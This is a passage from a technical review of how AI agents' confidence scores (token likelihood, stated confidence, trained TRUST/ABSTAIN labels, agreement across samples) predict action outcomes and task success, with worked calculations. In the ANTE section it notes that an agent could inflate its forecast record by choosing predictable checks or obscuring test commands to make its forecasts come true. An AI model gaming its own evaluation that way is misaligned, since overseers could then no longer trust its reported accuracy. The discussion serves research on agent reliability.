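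For at least 8.5% of the programs, the model predicted the right class but the wrong output. For example, two `KeyError` crashes can involve different missing columns and need different fixes. A first-token confidence of 0.99 in `KeyError` doesn't show which column is missing. Syntax errors are easy to predict because they are visible in the code. Timeouts are the hardest outcome to predict, possibly because running time depends on the size of the model and the data.

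The gap can be wider when the agent needs more than a run without errors. In some of Ko and colleagues' searches with MLE-World, programs finished but wrote submissions with missing identifiers or the wrong number of rows. For such a program, an accurate probability of "no error" could still mislead an agent that needs a valid submission. The migration agent has the same problem if it uses the probability that its script exits without an error, because the uniqueness rule may still be switched off.

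### What the confidence gate saves

Before choosing the thresholds for MLE-World's gate, Ko and colleagues used held-out programs to estimate how many accepted predictions would be wrong and how much running time the agent would save. They counted a predicted success as wrong if the predicted validation score was more than 5% off, and a predicted failure as wrong if it named the wrong error or the wrong cause.

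| Predicted outcome | Threshold | Accepted predictions that were wrong | Running time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.90 | 15.5% | 67.7% |
| Success | 0.50 | 17.8% | 99.6% |
| Failure | 0.83 | 15.0% | 55.9% |
| Failure | 0.56 | 19.9% | 87.7% |

Of the successes predicted with a confidence of at least 0.90, 15.5% were wrong. This is above the 10% maximum that the confidence might suggest, but it doesn't prove that the probabilities are miscalibrated, because they refer to the error class, while the gate's errors concern the validation score. A program can run cleanly and still score much lower than predicted.

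The score also appears to separate correct predictions from wrong ones only moderately well. If the share of programs matched the share of running time, about 23% of the predicted successes between the two thresholds would be wrong, compared with 15.5% of those above 0.90. For predicted failures, the same calculation gives about 29% against 15%. An agent could use the score to decide which predictions to check first, but it would still accept many errors.

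Ko and colleagues then used the gate in 12-hour searches on 17 machine-learning tasks. At each step, the agent considered several candidate programs, chose or wrote one with the help of the predicted outputs, and ran it if the confidence was too low. It also ran any program whose predicted score was the best so far, regardless of confidence. Across five ways of choosing the program, the gate reduced the time spent on real runs by 30% to 40%. The largest reduction was from 7.93 to 4.77 hours per search. The agent's final percentile on the competitions' human leaderboards changed by −0.9 to +4.7 points.

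It is less clear how much of this saving depends on confidence. All five methods used a threshold of 0.50 for predicted successes, which would have accepted nearly all of them on the held-out programs, going by running time. Much of the saving probably came from accepting almost every predicted success, although confidence may have been distributed differently during the searches. The evidence for the thresholds is also noisy. In tuning runs with a single random seed, one method finished at the 37th, 21st and 47th percentile with three pairs of thresholds, and the last two pairs differed only in the threshold for failures.

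A control experiment replaced the confidence gate with a random one that ran the program half the time when a run was optional. In eight-hour searches with one of the five methods, the random gate used 5.54 hours of real execution and the confidence gate used 4.49, or 19% less. Their final percentiles were almost the same, 47.4 for the random gate and 47.2 for the confidence gate. Ko and colleagues conclude that the savings depend on both how many runs the gate skips and which ones.

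The control doesn't quite establish that, because the two gates used different amounts of execution time. A random gate that ran fewer programs might also have used only 4.49 hours and found equally good solutions. A fairer control would adjust the random gate until both used the same number of hours. In separate eight-hour searches without a gate, the same method used 6.10 hours and reached only the 39.5th percentile. Skipping runs at random was therefore also associated with a better result than using no gate, perhaps because it left time for more search steps.

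In another experiment, Ko and colleagues held the starting point fixed by generating four candidate programs in each of 153 situations from recorded searches, then ran all of them. A candidate picked at random produced a valid submission 26.1% of the time. Picking among those that MLE-World predicted would finish with a usable score raised this to 41.9%. In 80 situations MLE-World predicted a usable score for none of the candidates, so the rule picked the one with the highest probability of "no error". The average gain in those situations was 2.3 percentile points, compared with 9.2 in the other 73. The predicted outcome seems to have been more useful than the probability attached to it, although the 80 situations were probably harder.

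Low confidence can also be a reason to try a program. One of the five methods adds an uncertainty bonus to the predicted score, so a promising program may be tried even if its prediction is unreliable. In a comparison that changed only this bonus, in the stage that improves working programs, the final percentile was 45.4 with the bonus and 38.6 without it. The standard errors were 2.4 and 3.5 points, so the difference could be chance.

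### Stated confidence about the better of two programs

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, tested verbalized confidence when a model predicts which of two machine-learning programs will score higher on a task's hidden test data. They formed 18,438 pairs from 895 working programs that agents had written for 26 tasks. For each pair, the model read the task, a report on the data and both programs. It then reasoned about them, picked a winner and stated a confidence between 0 and 1.

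DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the right program in 61.5% of pairs and GPT-5.1 in 58.8%. Guessing would get 50%, and a rule that always picked the more complex program got 50.8%. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

Better evidence improved DeepSeek's predictions. It was right 56.7% of the time when it saw only the task and the code, 59.0% when it also saw statistics about the data, and 61.3% when it saw a written analysis of those statistics. An analysis of unrelated data barely changed its accuracy (56.8%). In a separate test on 2,292 of the pairs, accuracy was 61.3% with step-by-step reasoning and 55.9% without it. A count of duplicate addresses would give the migration agent the same kind of evidence, and might improve its prediction more than a better confidence score would.

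Zheng and colleagues describe the stated confidence as well calibrated because accuracy rises with it. Rising accuracy shows that the confidence ranks predictions, but calibration requires the numbers themselves to match. Suppose a model states 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 equally often and is right 54%, 61% and 69% of the time. Accuracy rises at every step, and the overall accuracy is 61.3%, close to DeepSeek's. But the average confidence is 0.80, and the expected calibration error is

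$$\frac{(0.70-0.54)+(0.80-0.61)+(0.90-0.69)}{3} \approx 0.19.$$

The ranking is also weak in this example, with an AUROC of 0.57. A curve can therefore rise even when the score is badly calibrated and not very good at finding errors.

One quick test of calibration is to average the stated confidences. If DeepSeek's were calibrated, they would average 0.615, its accuracy. They should also rarely fall below 0.5, since a model that gives its chosen program less than an even chance of winning should choose the other one. This leaves a narrow range, and a prompt that asks for a number from 0 to 1 doesn't restrict the model to it.

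The distinction matters for ForeAgent, the agent that Zheng and colleagues built on these predictions. It writes ten candidate programs, compares them in pairs with a confidence threshold of 0.7, and runs the one that ranks highest. If the confidence is calibrated, the accepted comparisons are right at least 70% of the time. In the invented example, every stated confidence is at least 0.7, so ForeAgent would accept every comparison and be right 61% of the time. ForeAgent reached its best results in about a sixth of the time that a similar agent without predictions needed, but it also considered more candidates, so the speed-up doesn't measure the quality of the confidence score.

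A model's confidence about which of two programs is better also doesn't apply to a longer list. When DeepSeek ranked five programs at once, it put the best one first 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. An agent that is 80% sure one program beats another may have little reason to think the preferred program is the best of ten.

Running the programs can also give the wrong answer, because an agent normally sees only a validation score, which it computes on data set aside from training. The program with the better validation score also did better on the hidden test data in 72.2% of pairs. That is more accurate than DeepSeek's prediction, but a gate that treats execution as certain would overestimate the value of checking.

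### A label the model learns to write

In *ANTE*, Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to predict the result of each command before running it. The agent writes a short summary of the situation, then forecasts whether the test or script it is about to run will pass and whether the command will exit cleanly. Then it adds the word TRUST or ABSTAIN. An agent that writes ABSTAIN still makes a forecast and runs the command, but it doesn't commit to the forecast.

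The command's result shows whether the forecast was right, and reinforcement learning uses this to train the label. When a check gives a clear pass or fail, the model gains $\alpha$ for a trusted forecast that is right, loses $\gamma$ for a trusted forecast that is wrong, and loses a smaller amount $\kappa$ for abstaining. (A correctly predicted crash earns nothing.) If a forecast is right with probability $q$, trusting it earns on average

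$$q\alpha - (1-q)\gamma.$$

This is positive only if $q > \gamma/(\alpha+\gamma)$. To put that point at a chosen accuracy $q^*$, Ge and colleagues set the penalty to

$$\gamma = \frac{\alpha q^*}{1-q^*},$$

because then $\alpha + \gamma = \alpha/(1-q^*)$, and dividing $\gamma$ by this sum gives exactly $q^*$.

The cost of abstaining lowers the bar. The model does better by trusting whenever $q\alpha - (1-q)\gamma > -\kappa$, which rearranges to

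$$q > q^* - \frac{\kappa}{\alpha+\gamma}.$$

With the values used in training, $\alpha = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.0625$ and $\kappa = 0.02$, the target accuracy $q^*$ is 0.56, but trusting a forecast scores better than abstaining whenever accuracy is above 0.38. At an accuracy of 0.45, a trusted forecast loses 0.012 on average and an abstention loses 0.02. The threshold was set low because the model had first learned from examples that used ABSTAIN on every step that ran a check, and the penalty for abstaining encouraged it to stop always abstaining on these steps as its forecasts improved.

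TRUST is therefore a weak guarantee, because a model can maximise its expected reward by giving that label to a forecast that is more likely to be wrong than right. In the earlier example, where a failed migration costs fifty times as much as a rehearsal, the agent needs 98% confidence to skip the rehearsal. Making TRUST mean at least 98% confidence would require setting the penalty at 49 times the reward and training the model again. With a numerical score, the agent's software could raise the threshold without retraining.

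During reinforcement learning, the accuracy of the largest model's forecasts rose from 44% to 69% on steps where the check clearly passed or failed. The starting accuracy was low, since always forecasting the more common result would be right at least half the time. The model also chose the commands whose results it predicted, and its choices changed as it learned, so some of the improvement may come from running more predictable checks.

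Ge and colleagues guarded against one version of this problem. A forecast can also state that a command will give no pass-or-fail result, and a model could always make that come true by obscuring its test command. Ge and colleagues therefore gave no reward for such forecasts. Any agent that predicts its own actions can similarly improve its record by choosing actions whose results are obvious.

The share of forecasts labeled as trusted doubled during training, their accuracy rose above the 56% target, and abstentions became concentrated on the steps that stayed uncertain. This suggests that the model learned something about which forecasts to doubt. However, passing 56% is not strong evidence of that, since accuracy across all forecasts reached 69%. Comparing the accuracy of trusted and abstained forecasts at the same point in training is a better test.

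Even a large gap between them would make the label a coarse error signal. Suppose the model trusts 70% of its forecasts and gets 75% of those right, and gets 55% of the others right. Overall accuracy is then 69%, as in the trained model. It would have trusted 76% of its correct forecasts and 56% of its wrong ones, so the AUROC would be

$$0.5 + \frac{0.76-0.56}{2} = 0.60.$$

In one recorded run, an agent's ABSTAIN label correctly marked a forecast as doubtful, but the software ignored the label when it ranked possible actions. The agent was fixing a check in the Django web framework that accepted web addresses containing line breaks. At the seventh step it abstained, so the software sampled three alternative actions and ranked all four using only their forecasts. The top-ranked action was a script that the agent expected to pass, although this forecast was also labeled ABSTAIN. The script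 failed and exposed the bug.

### What would agreement among samples add?

None of these results measures agreement among repeated predictions of the same action. Ko and colleagues took one prediction per program, always choosing the most likely token. Zheng and colleagues ran each model three times and found that overall accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs, but we can't tell from this how often the runs agreed on individual pairs. Two runs that are each right 61.5% of the time could pick the same winner in between 23% and 100% of pairs. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 53% of pairs.

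Sampling MLE-World's error class many times at temperature 1 could add nothing to the likelihood score. The model doesn't reason before writing the class, so the samples would only estimate $p_{\max}$. The evidence on first-token confidence therefore also applies to this kind of sampling.

Sampling the whole log is different, because it can reveal disagreement that comes after the first token. If $c$ is the class and $o$ the terminal output, the total entropy is

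$$H(c, o) = H(c) + H(o \mid c),$$

and the first token reflects only $H(c)$. Suppose all ten samples predict a `KeyError`, but five blame the column `email` and five blame `customer_id`. The first-token confidence is close to 1, while the agreement about what to fix is 0.5. For the programs where MLE-World got the class right and the output wrong, this might expose some of the errors, provided that the wrong logs differ from one another.

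The software would have to group the sampled logs by meaning. For crashes, a good starting point is the judge model's rule, which was whether two logs point to the same repair. The rule works less well for successful runs, because results within 15% of each other don't form clear groups. For example, a predicted validation score of 0.88 matches both 0.77 and 0.99, but those two don't match each other. If the software compares each new log with the first member of a group, as Kuhn and colleagues do with answers, the groups depend on the order of the logs. Starting from 0.88 puts all three scores in one group, so agreement is 1.0. Starting from 0.77 leaves 0.99 on its own, and agreement falls to 0.67. Fixed ranges of scores would at least remove the dependence on order.

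Text environments make grouping harder still. Long and colleagues had models predict the next observation in terminals, software projects, Android apps and websites, among others. A judge model rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. A predicted web page can have a perfect layout and the wrong price, so evaluators have to define a correct prediction before computing an AUROC. Samples may also agree on layout only because every page of the site shares it. Their system marks records from earlier sessions as useful only for format if the facts in them may not apply. Grouping sampled pages by the facts that affect the agent's next step would likewise separate format from facts.

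Many actions also produce no visible output. Ten predictions of what a terminal prints after a file is moved may all be blank, even if they involve different destinations, so comparing the predicted observations would give an agreement of 1.0. In Long and colleagues' system, the model writes the changes to the environment's state along with the observation, so the software could compare the state changes too.

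Whether it is worth sampling several predictions depends on the model and the action. A typical MLE-World prediction has 160 tokens, so ten would take about 1,600. The large reasoning model that Ko and colleagues used for comparison typically wrote about 12,000 tokens per prediction, so ten would take about 120,000. Programs predicted to fail typically ran for 3 seconds, and those predicted to succeed ran for 115 seconds. An agent should just run a 3-second program. Sampling makes more sense for long runs and for actions that the agent can't undo.

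### When the same action can end differently

Some disagreement among samples reflects randomness in the outcome itself. In the logs that Ko and colleagues collected, the same program sometimes timed out in one run and finished in another. If a program finishes in 70% of runs, a gate that requires 90% agreement among samples will usually reject the predictions of even a perfect world model.

Running the program once doesn't help much in checking such a prediction. Two runs end the same way only 58% of the time, so using one run to predict the next is less accurate than always predicting that the program will finish, which is right 70% of the time. Similarly, a rehearsal of the migration will reliably reveal duplicate addresses, because the table's contents are fixed, but one successful rehearsal is poor evidence that the network won't stall in the real run.

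A single forecast also loses information when outcomes are random. Ge and colleagues show mathematically that an agent which ranks actions by one forecast each can choose badly even if its model of the environment is perfect. Suppose one command passes its test 80% of the time and another 50%, and the agent draws one forecast for each from the correct distribution. If it breaks ties at random, it picks the worse command 35% of the time. With ten forecasts for each command, this falls to about 8%. Disagreement among a command's forecasts reflects how often it passes, which is the information the agent needs to choose. Stated probabilities or likelihood scores would provide the same information with fewer calls if they matched the true pass rates.

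The data behind these studies contains less randomness than an agent would face. Ko and colleagues removed runs that failed because of network faults, memory limits on the host machine or competition for a graphics processor. When identical programs had different outcomes, they kept one record of each outcome. A program that finished nine times and timed out once would therefore count as one success and one timeout, which teaches the model that the probability of success is 0.5 instead of 0.9. This sensibly preserves rare outcomes in the training data, but it distorts the frequencies that a calibrated score should match.

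To find out whether disagreement among predictions is justified, an evaluation has to repeat the same action and compare the spread of the outcomes with the spread of the predictions. Twenty runs of a program that finishes 70% of the time would estimate that rate with a standard error of 0.10. Twenty runs of a short script are quick, but twenty runs of a program that trains for an hour take 20 hours of computing time.

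### Comparing the evidence

| Study | What the model predicts | Score | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | Error class, output and validation score of a program | Probability of the first token | Errors among accepted successes | 15.5% at a threshold of 0.90, 17.8% at 0.50 |
| Ko and colleagues | Same | Same | Time spent on real runs | 30–40% less than without a gate; 19% less than with a random gate |
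| Zheng and colleagues | Which of two programs scores higher | Stated number | Accuracy | 61.5% and 58.8% overall, rising with confidence |
| Ge and colleagues | Whether a check passes and the command exits cleanly | Trained label, TRUST or ABSTAIN | Forecast accuracy during training | From 44% to 69% overall; above 56% for trusted forecasts |

The scores can't be ranked from these rows, mainly because the predictions differ in difficulty. If an agent accepted every prediction without using a score, 22.1% of MLE-World's terminal outputs and 38.5% of DeepSeek's comparisons would be wrong. The likelihood score could therefore have a lower error rate only because its task is easier. Guessing also works better in some rows than in others. Random guessing picks the better of two programs half the time, while always naming the most common error class for a given task and stage of the search is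 right for 34.2% of MLE-World's programs.

The models also differed in their training for the task. MLE-World learned from about half a million logged runs on the same 17 tasks, the coding agents received rewards for accurate labels, and DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 had only a prompt. Similar training might greatly improve a prompted model's stated confidence, as it did in Cacioli's experiment with trivia questions.

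Each study also left out some of the cases where confidence is hardest to judge. Zheng and colleagues discarded ambiguous pairs, for which a good score should be close to 0.5. Ge and colleagues scored the label only when a check clearly passed or failed, which happened in 13.1% of the steps in their initial training data.

The coding agents' forecasts would suit a direct comparison of the three scores. Each forecast has token probabilities, a written label and a result that the software can check, and researchers could add a stated percentage and repeated samples for the same command. Training also rewards the agent when the probabilities of its forecast tokens match the results. But the agent reasons before it writes the forecast, which could push those probabilities close to 1 whether the forecast is right or wrong.

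## Do the scores predict task success, and does acting on them help?

Confidence scores can predict whether an agent will complete a task, but in several tests they did no better than a count of the steps taken so far. Even a score that predicts failure well may not help, because an agent that changes course in response can spoil a task it would otherwise have completed.

### Stated confidence against the step number

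Lin and colleagues had agents state, at each step, their confidence in their current action and the chance that the whole task would succeed. They tested four models, two on HotpotQA and two on ALFWorld. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, and the agents had up to six steps to answer each one. ALFWorld simulates household chores in text, and the agents had up to 50 steps per task.

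The researchers compared these forecasts with a baseline that used only the step number and was fitted to other runs. The table gives AUROCs over all steps for three of the models. A step counts as a success if its run eventually succeeded.

| Task and model | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Step number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
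| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, the step number predicted success clearly better than the stated forecast for both models. Llama's forecast was worse than chance, so an agent would have done better to ignore it. On HotpotQA, the forecast's small lead over the step number could be due to chance. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, finished the same questions in 2.7 steps on average. For Gemini, the step number was uninformative (0.495), and the stated forecast ranked runs reliably better than the step number did.

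The step number predicts failure in ALFWorld because successful runs stop early, while failing runs tend to continue until they reach the step limit. Suppose one run succeeds after 10 steps and another fails after 50. If we pick a random step from each, the step from the failed run is usually the later one, and ranking by step number alone gives an AUROC of 0.90. But at step 1 both runs have the same score. A high AUROC over all steps therefore doesn't show that a score can predict failure early in a run.

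The product of step confidences may benefit from the same effect. It can only stay the same or fall as a run gets longer, so it partly reflects the number of steps.

Stated forecasts were also far too high late in a run. Over the first ten steps in ALFWorld, Qwen's stated chance of success was 12 percentage points below the actual success rate of the runs still going. Over the last ten possible steps, it was 42 points above. Llama's forecast was already 30 points too high at the start and ended 83 points too high. Averaging over all steps can hide late overconfidence, because early underconfidence partly cancels it.

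Recalibrating forecasts doesn't make them better at separating successes from failures. After Lin and colleagues recalibrated Llama's forecasts, the calibration error fell below 0.001, but the AUROC was 0.498, about what random guessing would give. The recalibrated forecast for every step was close to 0.11, the average success rate.

A warning would have to come early to be useful. The first wrong step came about a third of the way through Qwen's runs and a fifth of the way through Llama's, and the average stated confidence in that action was about 0.85 for both models. In about 60% of runs with an error, the agent later regained the progress it had lost, measured by the number of steps an expert planner would still need. But at most one in ten of the runs with an error succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps the agent used to undo the error.

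### Why calibrated steps can give a miscalibrated task

As the coin-toss example showed, multiplying step confidences can mislead even if each is calibrated, because it assumes that the steps are independent. For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes, the exact formula is

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

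Suppose the migration agent's backup and schema change each succeed 90% of the time, and the agent correctly states 0.9 for each. If the steps are independent, both succeed with probability 0.81. If they share an overloaded server and their outcomes have correlation $\rho = 0.5$, the probability is $0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.855$. If they always fail together, it is 0.90. The agent's confidence in each step is the same in all three cases.

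The relative gap grows with the number of steps. In ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying Qwen's actual success rates for the first 20 steps gives 49%, but 62% of runs got through those steps without an error. For 50 steps, the product is 14%, but 27% of runs had no errors.

Overconfidence about individual steps can cause more error than dependence between them. If an agent states 0.9 for each of four independent steps that succeed 70% of the time, the product is 0.66, but the true probability that all four succeed is 0.24. In Lin and colleagues' chains of four unrelated questions, calibration error rose from 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers to 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. Errors showed signs of correlation in only one of the four conditions tested. The correlation there was weak (0.09), and overconfidence in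 the single answers contributed about ten times as much to the error as the correlation did.

The product also treats any failed step as a failure of the whole task. A migration agent whose connection times out can try again, so the task may still succeed. A direct forecast of task success avoids both assumptions, but the ALFWorld results show how poor an untrained model's forecasts can be.

### Training an agent to predict its own success

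Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to make this forecast in ALFWorld, in the text-adventure games of TextWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. With each action, the model stated its confidence $c$ that the run would succeed. When the run ended, every step received a reward of

$$1 - (c - Y)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is highest when $c = p$.

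In the first experiment, the model trained on recorded runs. The table gives AUROCs over all steps of other recordings. Token entropy is related to the likelihood scores and is computed from the model's probabilities for all possible tokens at each position. The last column gives the AUROC for the trained model's confidence after removing the part that step number and output length can predict.

| Environment | Stated, before training | Token entropy, before training | Stated, after training | Step number and output length only | Stated, after training, adjusted |
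|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.741 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.667 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.806 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Training made a previously uninformative confidence score predictive of success, and the adjusted figures show that the improvement did not come only from tracking the step number. But in ALFWorld and TextWorld, step number and output length still predicted success better than the trained confidence did. The WebShop result looks best but is based on only about 20 successes.

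Before training, token entropy was the better signal, and it required no extra text. After training, the model assigned much higher probabilities to the tokens it chose, and the AUROC of token entropy fell to 0.399 in TextWorld and 0.430 in WebShop. A likelihood score that worked with an agent's old model may therefore not work with a newly trained one.

In the second experiment, the agent trained on its own live runs in ALFWorld. Hathidara measured AUROC over only the first three steps, where the step number predicts success no better than chance. AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, depending on the reward, while an agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format reached 0.708. Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.419 to at most 0.115, but much of that drop came from learning that success is rare. Before training, the agent's average stated confidence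 was 0.475, although only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful runs.

A score can predict success by detecting easy tasks or by detecting attempts that are going well. To separate these, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. AUROC in the first three steps was 0.606 before training and 0.585 to 0.661 after it, with no significant improvement. The comparisons used 7 to 13 tasks, so they could have missed a modest gain. Training had mainly taught the agent to recognize sooner which tasks it would fail.

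That is enough to justify handing a difficult migration to a person before the agent starts. It's less useful for deciding whether to abandon one that is half finished. In live TextWorld runs, the trained agent got better at distinguishing between attempts at the same task early on, but Hathidara couldn't determine whether the calibration reward was responsible. In live WebShop runs, fewer than 2% of attempts succeeded, too few to test the score.

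### Agreement across whole runs

One can also run a task several times and check whether the agent behaves the same way, instead of asking how confident it is. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave 200 HotpotQA questions to agents based on four models and ran each question ten times. Agents were right 82% to 87% of the time when they used at most two different sequences of actions, compared with 41% to 65% when they used four or more.

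Mehta compared consistency with a rating from 0 to 100 that the model gave after each run, using 100 of the questions and five runs per question.

| Model | Consistency across runs | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.651 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5 | 0.734 | 0.547 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.739 | 0.481 |

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, found the opposite on other tasks. They ran three newer models ten times on each task in ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.769, compared with 0.632 for Mehta's count of different action sequences. In AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, the count was no better than chance.

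Counting whole sequences measures agreement crudely because one extra action makes two runs count as different. Ma and colleagues instead compare the actions that runs take from the same state. If $n_v$ runs pass through state $v$, the agreement there is the share of the $n_v(n_v-1)/2$ pairs of runs that choose the same action. The task's score averages this agreement over states, with more weight for states that more runs visit.

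In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Five runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop, so 20 of the 45 pairs of runs (0.44) agreed on the first action. All ten runs later reached a second countertop, took the same actions from there and succeeded. Counting sequences would make the early differences look like a sign of failure, while the new score also reflects the later agreement. The new score had an average AUROC of 0.811, slightly better than stated confidence. It did worst in WebShop (0.636 to 0.718), possibly because shopping follows the same few steps whether or not the agent buys the right product.

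The two studies may disagree about stated confidence because an agent can judge its success more easily after an ALFWorld run than after a HotpotQA run. Both studies collected the rating after the run, when an ALFWorld agent can often see whether it put the saltshaker on the cabinet. A HotpotQA run ends with an answer that looks equally complete whether it is right or wrong. This would also explain why stated confidence did well for Ma and colleagues in ALFWorld but poorly for Lin and colleagues, who asked for it during the run. The models also differed, so this is only a guess.

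Agreement across runs gives one score per task, so no formula for it can show which of the ten runs failed. Ma and colleagues counted a task as a success if at least half its runs succeeded, which measures whether the agent can usually do the task. Task difficulty also explains much of Mehta's result. After Mehta controlled for how often all the models got a question right, the link between consistency and correctness remained strong for Gemini 3 Pro, became weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude.

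Repeated runs can also agree on a wrong result. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) cites a further study by Mehta in which agents working on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, repeatedly agreed on fixes that silently did the wrong thing.

Repeating the migration makes little sense, because the agent can't run it ten times on the live database and would learn more from one rehearsal on a copy. Agreement across runs is most useful when an agent can repeat a task safely but can't see whether it succeeded, as with a research question.

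### Recoveries minus harms

When a score marks a task as doubtful, the agent can withhold its result or try to improve it. Withholding raises accuracy on the remaining tasks but doesn't make any more results correct. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, Llama's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 73.6% to 87.2%, but it answered only 53.8% of them all, so it got about 47 of every 100 questions right instead of 74. Taking the majority answer of three runs is a way to improve results, but it raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points across the four models.

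Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, derives what a gate gains by replacing doubtful answers. Let $g = 1$ if the gate fires, and let $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ be 1 if the original and the replacement are right and 0 if they are wrong. If the gate doesn't fire, nothing changes. If it fires, accuracy changes only when exactly one of the two answers is right. The change in accuracy is therefore

$$\Delta = P(g=1, Y_0=0, Y_1=1) - P(g=1, Y_0=1, Y_1=0),$$

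or recoveries minus harms. Now let $e$ be the share of replaced answers that were wrong, $r$ the share of those that the replacement corrects, and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

$$\Delta = P(g=1)\,[\,e r - (1-e)h\,].$$

Suppose the gate flags 20 of 100 migration plans, and 12 of the 20 are wrong. The agent writes a new plan for each, which corrects a quarter of the wrong plans (three) and spoils a quarter of the right ones (two), for a net gain of one successful migration. That averages 0.05 extra successes per new plan, so writing one is worthwhile only if it costs less than 5% of the value of a successful migration.

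A better confidence score raises $e$ but doesn't change $r$. If all 20 doubtful plans were wrong, the gain would rise to five migrations. But if the plans fail because the agent can't see the duplicate addresses, new plans written from the same prompt will probably fail too. If they all do, $r = 0$ and there is no gain, even with a perfect score.

Sethi tested three methods with a small model in MiniHouse, a simple text environment with household tasks. Each method took extra samples at every step and used their agreement to choose the next action. Agreement averaged over a run separated successful from failed runs with AUROCs of 0.914, 0.943 and 0.990. But each method succeeded on the same 11 of 30 tasks as the model did without extra samples, while making 2.5 to 4.6 times as many calls.

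These results show that a good ranking doesn't necessarily lead to better outcomes, but they don't explain why. Sethi didn't record how often the methods replaced an action in this experiment, so we can't tell whether the replacements failed or were rare. The agreement scores were also averages over finished runs, so an agent wouldn't have them when deciding what to do next.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) reports that some interventions did great harm. The researchers trained a small separate model, called a critic, to predict failure from a partial run. Its score is not one of the three signals this reference compares, but the problem of acting on a score is the same. On held-out tasks the critic had an AUROC of 0.936, though run length may have contributed to this because each step had the label of its whole run. When the critic predicted failure, the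 software either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning to the agent's prompt.

On HotpotQA, the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Two other models lost up to 7 points, and none gained. On GAIA, a set of research and tool-use tasks, every model did worse with every version of the intervention.

Vasudev and colleagues explain this by comparing whole runs with and without the critic. Let $p$ be the agent's usual failure rate, $r$ the share of failures that intervention turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. Intervention helps if $pr > (1-p)d$, which rearranges to

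$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, intervention rescued about 12% of failures and ruined about 56% of successes. At those rates it could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time, and the agent failed 89% of the time. The expected gain was therefore $0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56 \approx 0.045$, or about 4.5 points. On all 202 tasks, the largest clearly established gain was 2.8 points. If an agent usually succeeds, the same interventions would ruin far more tasks than they rescued.

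A trial like this takes little effort compared with the harm a bad gate could do once deployed, but its estimates are rough. At a success rate of about 11%, a run of 50 tasks contains only five or six successes that the gate could turn into failures. Repeating the runs with different random seeds makes the estimates somewhat more precise.

### Comparing scores on four errors

We can't tell from Sethi's MiniHouse AUROCs which of the three methods has the best score, because each method took its own actions and its score was tested only on the resulting runs. Sethi also compared several scores directly on the same 60 answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Mean token log-probability had an AUROC of 0.821, and agreement with three extra samples had an AUROC of 0.750.

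Token likelihood scored higher, but the data can't show that either signal is better. Only four of the 60 answers were wrong, and the 95% intervals were 0.475 to 1.000 for the log-probability and 0.500 to 1.000 for sample support.

We can reconstruct the 0.750 by hand. All three samples agreed with the original answer on 58 of the 60 problems. The other two answers were both wrong, so they scored below all 56 right answers. The remaining two errors tied with every right answer. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is

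$$\frac{2 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5}{4} = 0.75.$$

If the samples had revealed one more error, their AUROC would have been 0.875, higher than that of token likelihood. That one answer would have changed the result by more than the difference between the scores. The number of errors should therefore appear next to any AUROC, because a test with thousands of answers can still contain very few errors.

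The treatment of ties matters just as much. Counting them as losses in this example would lower the 0.75 to 0.50. On another set of 50 problems, counting ties correctly raised the AUROC of agreement among four samples from 0.870 to 0.919. Ties also affect selective prediction. The 30 answers with the highest agreement had a measured accuracy of 100%, but the cutoff fell within a group of eight tied answers, and keeping different ones could have lowered the accuracy to as little as 96.7%.

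There were also too few errors for even a perfect gate to produce a significant result. A gate that replaces only wrong answers could have improved at most four of the 60, and if all four changes were improvements, a two-sided test would give $p = 2 \times 0.5^4 = 0.125$. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six improvements. Sethi could have calculated this before running the experiment.

A test also can't show whether a gate helps if the gate never triggers. In a larger experiment with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Sethi tested three methods that replace an answer when rewordings of the prompt, or extra samples, don't support it. None of them replaced any answers on 60 GSM8K problems. Each method still solved the same one problem that the plain model had missed, probably by chance, since the model sometimes gave different answers to that problem even when the request and settings were identical.

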